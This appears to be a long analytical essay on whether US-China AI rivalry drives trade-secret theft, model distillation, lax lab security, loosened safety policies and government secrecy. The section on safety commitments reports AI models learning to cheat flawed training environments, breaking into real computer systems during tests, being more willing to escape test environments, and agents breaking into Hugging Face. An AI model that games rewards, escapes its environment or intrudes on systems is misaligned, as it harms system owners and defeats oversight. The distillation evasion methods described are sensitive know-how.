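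In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called the espionage verdict the first of its kind involving AI. Economic espionage requires that the thief know or intend that a foreign government will benefit, and in August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence. Prosecutors had pointed to Ding's application to a Chinese government talent programme, in which he wrote that he wanted to help China match the rest of the world in computing infrastructure. But he applied late in 2023, and the judge had to decide what he knew or intended while he was copying the files, which he had finished doing in April of that year.

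Ding's trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, published while his appeal was under way, reported that the State Department had imposed sanctions on his business network in October. The sanctions covered five entities, according to Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026).

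The man in this case was trying to get rich. He began stealing in May 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and before the United States placed its first broad limits on selling AI chips to China that October. An AI race can therefore hardly explain why he started. The talent programme, however, might implicate the state. A government that offers funding to engineers who bring expertise home gives some of them a reason to bring their employer's files too, even if it never orders a theft or knows about one.

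### Answers by the million

Chinese companies wanted the answers of American models so they could train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. The most valuable answers include the chain of thought, the model's step-by-step reasoning. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes reasoning as the most expensive ability to build and the one in which American companies lead most clearly. American companies often hide the chain of thought from customers, so distillers use prompts designed to make the model write it out anyway.

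In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's paid interface, according to Just Security, a law and policy website. In February 2026, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, as Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* reported. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of these, so DeepSeek, whose cheap models had received the most press coverage, used Claude much less than MiniMax did. OpenAI made similar accusations, and Google said that attempts to copy its Gemini models had increased over the previous year.

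The White House took up the complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns through "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*). The State Department sent a cable asking its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Trump was about to visit Beijing to seek economic concessions, so the memo may have been partly a bargaining move.

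In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published the most detailed official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) to the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that models process, in millions of requests since at least late 2024.

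According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the authorities say that DeepSeek used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3, and that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, one of the most advanced Chinese models. By mid-2026, Z.AI alone had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

American companies refuse to serve customers in China, so the distillers go through resellers known as transfer stations, which hide where requests come from. They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and spread their questions across them. If a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of this activity, such as an account that is in use around the clock. The agencies advise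 providers to send suspects to weaker models without telling them, or to vary the answers to make them less useful as training material. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that providers will sometimes suspect ordinary customers, who will then get worse answers without knowing why.

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party went further, concluding that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on abilities extracted from American models. Their seven-month joint investigation was mainly about why American companies adopt Chinese models, and the companies that supplied documents and briefings were users of AI, such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The committees cite federal investigations for the harvesting of outputs, so their report gives little independent support to the September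 advisory, although they did receive classified briefings and consult AI developers. In the same finding, they say that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. If those firms sell the data openly, that part of China's progress does not come from theft.

China denies all the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called those made in April "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*) and said that Beijing takes intellectual property very seriously. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

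American companies are best placed to know what happened because they can see the traffic on their own services, but they also stand to gain if the US government holds back their Chinese competitors. Still, three agencies have now named specific models on both sides, and a general denial does little to rebut that.

### Whether distillation is theft

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* points out, and the agencies themselves call it a legitimate and useful technique. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies also distill each other's models. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models.

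The American complaint is that the Chinese companies got the outputs by breaking the terms of use, opening accounts under false identities and getting around a ban on serving China. One argument against calling this theft is that the companies paid for many of the answers and the American developers still have their models. But the price the developers charge for answers doesn't cover using them to help a competitor, and they never offered their models' hidden reasoning for sale.

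Whether an act is legally theft or only a breach of a supplier's terms makes little difference to a leader worried about its lead, because the lead shrinks by the same amount either way. The distinction matters more when the act is used as evidence about the race, because breaking a supplier's terms is a much smaller step than sending a spy, and companies will do it for much smaller rewards.

### How much of China's progress it explains

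Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation has contributed to China's AI progress. The agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. Dmitri Alperovitch, who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, and the House committees attribute "much" of that progress to it. These judgements are compatible, but none includes a percentage.

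The advisory also disputes DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. This correction to the cost is fair, but it doesn't show how good the model would have been without that data.

The amount of distilled text can understate or overstate how much it helped a company. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion is a tiny share. But they can use distilled answers late in training to teach a model how to reason through a problem, when a small number of good examples can make a large difference. Those examples don't help much unless the company already has a strong model, and distillation cannot explain how it got one.

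The gap between American and Chinese models has become short in at least one field, cyberattack capability. According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That would be consistent with Zhipu copying American models as they appear, having good researchers of its own, or both.

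### No confirmed theft of weights

The April memo and the September advisory accuse Chinese companies of copying outputs, and Ding's files were about infrastructure. By December 2026 no theft of a leading American company's weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. But a company might fail to notice such a theft, and a company or government that did notice might keep quiet. Oscar Seborer's spying on the Manhattan Project, for example, stayed hidden for 70 years.

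Chinese companies were still extracting answers from the newest American models through distillation campaigns in 2026, so they probably did not have those models' weights. A company with Claude's weights and enough chips to run them could question its own copy and read the hidden reasoning, and it would not need false accounts. A Chinese intelligence service might have the weights and not share them.

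If American companies were as poorly defended in 2025 as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum judged, good security probably does not explain the lack of known thefts. Perhaps China had no need to steal weights, because distillation is cheap and easy to deny, and the penalty for being caught is usually a closed account.

### Whether the race caused any of this

Chinese industrial espionage was extensive before anyone spoke of an AI race. In 2020 Christopher Wray, then head of the FBI, said that his agents started investigating another case of suspected Chinese spying roughly every ten hours (California Insider, *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI infrastructure secrets for Chinese ventures*). Other countries trying to catch up technologically have also spied. American spies roamed Britain around 1800 looking for new machines and workers who could run them (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017, *Industrial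 Espionage and Productivity*). Some theft from American AI companies was therefore to be expected once they had something worth taking.

Much of what the Chinese companies took is what any business would want. DeepSeek wanted help with legal work, and others of the six wanted help with customer service. An American company, xAI, did something similar, though it had no rival state to catch up with and no export controls to get around. The campaigns also grew as the models became more useful and more profitable, which would have attracted copiers even without a race between states.

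There is some evidence of state involvement. The three agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web stresses that awareness doesn't mean the government directed the campaigns, and that the agencies call even awareness only likely. The Jamestown Foundation found that researchers linked to the Chinese army and defence industry do much of the published Chinese work on distilling models without detection. That shows military interest, but the researchers published their work, so it was not closely guarded.

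Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that promises of fortune had sparked the thefts and that a Communist Party desperate to overtake America had emboldened the thieves. This is plausible, because a government on friendly terms with Washington might have stopped its best-known companies from opening false accounts with American suppliers, and Beijing seems to have let them carry on. But Beijing had also tolerated plenty of theft in industries where there was no race.

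Export controls connect the rivalry to distillation more directly. The United States limits chip sales to China to keep its lead, and a company short of chips has more reason to distil, because it saves computing power. If the shortage did lead Chinese companies to copy American models, the race encouraged the copying through American policy. Glitz and Meyersson similarly describe East Germany's industrial spying as largely a response to the Western trade embargo. But xAI's example suggests that companies with free access to chips also distil when they can, so the controls probably explain some of the scale of distillation and not the practice itself.

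On this record, Ding's theft and most of the distillation would probably have happened for commercial gain even without a race between states. Evidence that Chinese intelligence officers ran agents inside American AI companies would change that judgement.

Speakers at a House hearing in June 2026 warned against broad anti-China measures. Most such measures would affect honest Chinese engineers but not distillers who hide behind resellers. Similarly, a ban on foreign-born physicists at Los Alamos would have excluded the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs, but also Hans Bethe and Edward Teller.

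### What East Germany gained by spying

Economists can rarely measure what a country gains from industrial espionage, because spy agencies do not publish records of what they steal. East Germany is an exception. Its security service, the Stasi, logged every item that its informants in the West sent home, and the database, which covers 189,725 items from 1970 to 1989, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall.

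Glitz and Meyersson sorted the items into 16 industries by keyword. They then tested whether industries that received more stolen information over three years closed more of their productivity gap with West Germany over the next three. They measured total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between industries, the initial gap, and patents, which were a proxy for each side's own research.

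The Stasi might have spied hardest in industries that were about to catch up anyway, which would make the spying look more useful than it was. To address this, the economists used only the flow of information they would expect from informants already in place in 1970, before any later change in the Stasi's priorities. In another check, they used informants who stopped reporting, often because they had retired or lost their jobs. Both methods gave a larger effect than the simple comparison. The stolen information also barely predicted how 18 other countries performed against West Germany, as expected if only East Germany benefited from it.

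In the final version of their study, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimate that without espionage the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The 2017 version implied about 6 percent, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Even the smaller effect was worth far more than East Germany spent on spying. It amounted to about 4.6 billion euros of output in 1988, while the foreign intelligence service spent some tens of millions of marks a year on operations.

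Computers and electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most, is the closest to AI. In the 2017 version, West German productivity in that industry was 376 percent higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 percent higher in 1989. Without the spying, the 1989 gap would have been 562 percent. The theft slowed East Germany's decline relative to a fast-moving leader but didn't stop it.

Theft helped East Germany most in industries where it was already close to West Germany, presumably because its engineers could understand and use what they received. Chinese AI companies are only months behind the leaders, so by this measure they are well placed to benefit from theft. Most of East Germany's benefit came from the items the Stasi rated very valuable, which were under 3 percent of those it assessed. Items with low ratings also seemed to help more than those with average ratings, which is hard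 to explain.

East German spying also seems to have displaced research at home. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. If distillation has the same effect on Chinese companies, it will keep them close behind the Americans but make them less able to overtake them. But East German managers worked in a planned economy that did little to reward invention, while Chinese AI companies compete fiercely with one another and have good reason to keep up their own research.

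Glitz and Meyersson found no evidence that spying benefited East Germany more in the industries where it found importing hardest. This is awkward for the argument about export controls, because those industries should have benefited most if an embargo makes stolen knowledge more valuable. The embargo may have led East Germany to steal more without making each stolen item more useful.

### Why stolen weapons designs often disappoint

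Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2018) are much more sceptical about theft, at least for weapons. They argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that modern weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder than it was a century ago, even though computers and global trade have made information easier to get. They compare Germany's attempt to match the British navy before the First World War with China's attempt to copy American stealth fighters.

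One of their reasons is that a thief needs laboratories, test ranges and skilled staff before a design is any use. In The Washington Post's *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (2019), they give the example of the Soviet Union, which obtained designs for the Concorde airliner but lacked the metallurgy to reproduce it. They also point out that engineers never write everything down. When the US Navy tried to refurbish its Trident warheads in the 1990s, it could not make Fogbank, a material from the 1980s. The people who knew how had left, and rediscovering the method took more than a decade and $69 million.

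Tiny errors can also ruin a weapon. Andrea and Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019, *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*) that China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its best engines still exploded in ground tests. Political scientists had objected that a determined state will find a way. The Gillis replied that some processes take years of practice, however determined the state is.

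The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) accepts much of this about the Soviet Union but argues that China is better placed. Chinese factories are part of the supply chains that produce advanced technology, and Chinese students and universities contribute to research worldwide, so China can lawfully acquire much of the unwritten knowledge that Soviet spies could not get.

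The Gillis' argument applies well to what Ding took. Plans for a chip or a data centre are like plans for an engine, and a country that lacks the most advanced chip factories can make only limited use of them. The argument applies badly to weights, because a copied file is identical to the original. Distillation falls in between, because it provides examples of what a good model does but none of the unwritten skill that went into building it. The Gillis add that stolen information helps most when the thief is "almost there", with one or two obstacles left. This agrees with the East German evidence, and China's best AI companies fit the description fairly well.

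## Security and safety commitments at American AI companies under competition

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, so keeping the model out of foreign hands depends mostly on the company that trained it. A race could lead companies to neglect their security and safety work, as Brundage expects, or to guard their models more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading American developers, have disclosed enough about their precautions for a rough test of these two possibilities.

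### Which attacker each security level should stop

RAND's five-level security scale comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who ranked attackers by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. A company reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers at that level.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
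| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, when the target is a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

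The last step is by far the largest. A government might still consider a billion-dollar theft worth the money, since developing one of the best models costs billions.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular of a report its chief executive co-wrote, lists 38 distinct ways to attack model weights. A company has to defend against all of them, and at the higher security levels this interferes with research. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says both companies would have to cut systems off from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that she thinks these measures could slow model development.

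OpenAI has already accepted some of this inconvenience. While it was developing its o1 model in 2024, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office, according to Babel's Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article. The company also keeps much of its technology on computers with no internet connection and requires a fingerprint to enter some rooms. Restricting who can discuss a project also stops colleagues outside it from pointing out mistakes, which is why Oppenheimer relaxed such restrictions at Los Alamos.

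Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways of stealing them and proposes a separate set of five security levels. The secrets are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a thief can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Protecting them therefore means restricting what researchers tell each other, which would probably slow a company in a hurry more than any other precaution.

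Time is a further obstacle. Arnold pointed out in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to specify what level five requires of a data centre, calls for standards that disrupt work as little as possible.

### At or slightly below level three

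On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Rosen said on the record that the two companies were "not even fully" at level three, well below what they would need against China.

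Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had put the companies at level two or three in 2025. Both judgements are rough, but they suggest that the companies' security has improved little while their models have become much more valuable to thieves.

Anthropic replied that defending against states needed more investment and was a matter of national security that required companies and government to work together. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used many layers of protection, including AI tools, according to the Greek news site Protothema. Anthropic had already conceded in an August risk report that its defences were not good enough against sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state hackers, and added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. Insiders belong to level three on RAND's scale, so this admission is consistent with a rating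 slightly below three.

A low rating doesn't show that racing is the cause, because even a company without rivals might spend too little on security when much of the harm from a theft would fall on the country. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies should "frankly be required to do a lot more". Such a requirement would suit the problem whether it came from racing or from companies not bearing the full harm of a theft.

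Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus. Skilled engineers and time are much scarcer than money, and competition makes both scarcer still.

Both companies have nevertheless put more effort into security as the threat grew. OpenAI began tightening its rules in 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI said was built partly by distillation. OpenAI said it was not responding to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*. The company was also acting on official warnings about Chinese espionage, so in this case rivalry with China seems to have raised spending on security.

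Anthropic made a bigger change in April 2026, when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training, and paused work on most new product features. It had judged that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and that most had done so by early summer. The December rating came months after these changes, which suggests that level four is still far off.

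### The six-week delay

In its prospectus of 26 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed a new model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by more than a month to strengthen its protection against theft. Anthropic also warned investors that such delays could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

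Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a fuller account on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which called for laws to slow AI development and described what Anthropic was doing in the meantime. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, "primarily" to improve weight security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

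Anthropic had by then moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems.

In September, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) had cited analysts who said that no leading company would slow down if this risked giving rivals an advantage. Anthropic's delay is evidence against this view, but critics doubt that it hurt the company much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one. The writer still believes that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus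 carries legal risk. Anthropic also released two new models on 9 November, so its customers noticed no gap. A LessWrong commenter suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though partly because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

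The delay also has to be weighed against the company's speed. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of the year, a company working at double speed would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as before.

### Promises that depend on rivals

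Both companies have published policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous, and both have loosened them to account for competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

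Relaxing safeguards because a competitor lacks them makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, refusing to supply them from another prevents less harm. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because every poorly controlled system adds its own danger, whatever other companies have released. A clause that allows this also lets the most careless developer lower the standard at every company that has one. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under its clause, so the effect so far is that outsiders can rely less on the company's commitments.

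Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe, and it replaced this promise with more flexible responses. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead." Anthropic thus gave its rivals' progress as the reason for weakening a safety promise, as the claim about racing predicts.

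An earlier retreat by Anthropic is weaker evidence because the company did not mention competitors. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before releasing a model that needed the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards without having fully defined the fourth level, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and said that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic may simply have found that its first policy was badly designed.

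Anthropic held back more often after it dropped the pledge than it was known to have done before. It held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei said that it had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result, according to Tech Trenches. Problems in training show that working quickly had affected its safety work. Its models learn partly in reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks that reward success automatically. If a task is flawed, a model can earn the reward by cheating, and may learn to cheat more widely. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

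Some flawed environments still got through. Anthropic suspects that they contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July, in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model was more willing than Anthropic's released models to escape its test environment and attack other systems. This is the most concrete evidence from inside a developer that speed reduced safety, although Anthropic does not say that a competitor set the pace.

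After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI also paused some training after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes an AI commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, who hoped that next time the companies would pause before an incident. OpenAI took a similar step on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

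### How much goes to safety

Spending is the hardest part of the claim to test because companies publish little about it. The best figure comes from Anthropic, which used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research on safety work in a sample week in July 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. This figure is conservative because work that advanced safety and capability equally was counted as capability work. It also covers only one week at one company, and there is no earlier figure to show whether competition has reduced the share.

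Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its measurements, including how it divides computing power, to shift if developers coordinated on pace. It doesn't say in which direction, but the statement suggests that competition affects them. Anthropic's draft prospectus described safety as "resource-intensive" and said it competes with computing power and staff for limited funds. It also said that staying at the frontier inherently involves a continuous series of releases. If Anthropic published a monthly figure for the share of computing power it devotes to safety, outsiders could see whether that share falls when a rival releases a better model.

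### When competition or government demands more safety

Amodei argues that competition can also make companies safer. He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He sees a similar effect with some customers. His evidence is his own experience, but the draft prospectus called the returns on safety spending unclear, although it expressed a belief that the market would reward such spending.

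Competition helped to spread one safety commitment among American AI companies, but it also limited how fully they carried it out. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon made the same commitment. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls both excellent but says that neither company has given full access, partly because each has intellectual property to hide.

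Governments have imposed some precautions that do not depend on what rivals do. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply, alongside its own policy, and thezvi takes this as a warning that companies may publish a framework to satisfy the law but not use it to make their real decisions.

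### American rivals and China

Most of this pressure comes from other American companies. Amodei writes that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic waited six weeks, it would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about 12 to 23 percent of a six-to-twelve-month lead over China. The United States as a whole would lose less than that, because OpenAI and the others would carry on in the meantime. Fear of China is therefore a poor reason for a single company to refuse to slow down, though a much better one for the whole American industry to refuse.

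Amodei uses it in that second way. He rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that in September he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on a slower pace while their governments kept advanced chips from China and did more to protect models from theft. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post guessed that the companies now feel freer to slow down because they have made distillation harder and Chinese developers have started to fall behind. If that is right, the pressure from China was real and has eased, but no company has said this.

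OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an open letter in favour of pacing, so American rivals may be willing to slow down together. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult and would need the government's support. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The race between states thus affects the companies mainly through the US government's decisions. If a president refuses a joint slowdown for fear of losing to China, each company must decide alone how much of its lead over the others to give up.

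## Secrecy in the United States and open models from China

In September 2026 Xi Jinping visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Afterwards President Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This is a plain statement of the leading country's incentive for secrecy. But Trump was declining to share more with China, which does not explain the secrets that American companies and agencies were already keeping.

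The stated reasons for secrecy may not be the real ones. A company would rather cite safety than profit, and officials often cite national security because the law then lets them withhold documents. Their actions are a better guide, such as whether they lifted a restriction once the stated danger had passed.

### What a leader can hide

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others, and that these choices affect a race differently.

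Publishing methods tightens the race, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a long lead can take the six months, but in a tight race a less careful rival would overtake it. Hiding methods can therefore make a race safer if the leader uses its lead to work on safety.

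He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good as long as it did not reveal much else. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their AI can do and much less about whether it is safe. They can more easily fool themselves about safety, so they have more to gain from outside critics.

Openness about capabilities gives society time to prepare and lets governments see when they might need to step in, but it can also make rivals more reckless, as it does in the formal models when a race is close and decisive.

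Bostrom also considered a developer that publishes freely while advanced AI is far off and becomes secretive later. This would bring most of the early benefits of openness with few drawbacks, but nobody could treat the early openness as a promise to share the final product.

### Training methods and unreleased models

American companies have done roughly that. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly presented their latest work at conferences, and OpenAI had made openness part of its brand. The companies benefited from allowing this, because talented researchers want to build a reputation and prefer employers who let them publish.

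OpenAI had changed its approach by March 2023, when its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. The report cited competition and the safety implications of large models as the reasons. It did not mention China, and OpenAI's closest competitors at the time were American. OpenAI later tightened secrecy further, and did so faster after DeepSeek released its rival model. This is better evidence that a foreign competitor makes a company more secretive, but by the time of that release OpenAI had been withholding its methods for almost two years.

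Companies also use models internally before the public knows what they can do. Every developer tests a product before selling it, and a model's hacking ability is another reason to delay release. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Reserving a strong model for internal use also gives a company a commercial advantage, because models now do much of the work of building their successors.

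The danger of misuse is a good reason to keep a model from the public, but not to hide its abilities from governments and safety researchers. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks companies for access to their models up to 30 days before release. A company that uses a model for months without planning to release it has little reason to offer access under the order.

Foreign governments have to guess the size of the lead from the models they can see. Even President Trump seems unsure of it. He said it was at least a year, perhaps a year and a half, and added that some people say two. Amodei's estimate is lower.

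### The government's testing framework

The June order also called for a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models. The White House had finished it by early August and briefed the companies it had invited, but decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order requires secrecy only for the process for measuring a model's hacking abilities. This secrecy is easy to defend, since a detailed test of hacking skills can also serve as a guide to hacking.

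The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the rest private (Semafor, *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*). A spokesperson later said only that the government does not broadcast everything that is unclassified (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it objected that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release their models and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The government agreed to a deal with the nonprofit that month but then declined to produce the key documents, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing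 Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) sets out the legal grounds for withholding the records. For the seven-page framework, officials cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the privacy of internal deliberations. They also withheld 28 messages naming the "trusted partners" that get early access to models, partly because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists. These grounds cover commercial confidentiality and danger from misuse. "National security" could include rivalry with China, but the term is too broad to show that rivalry was the reason.

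A struggle inside the administration may explain some of the secrecy. In June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the order. Some of their colleagues thought the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was trying to gain more control over testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Security agencies usually keep their work secret, so giving them a larger role in testing could reduce publication even if nobody was thinking about China.

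Rivalry is easier to see in the administration's support for rapid development, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* attributes to a belief that the United States must outpace China. Trump had earlier called off signing a first version of the order because he did not want the government to slow innovation. This helps explain why the reviews are voluntary, but not why their standards are secret.

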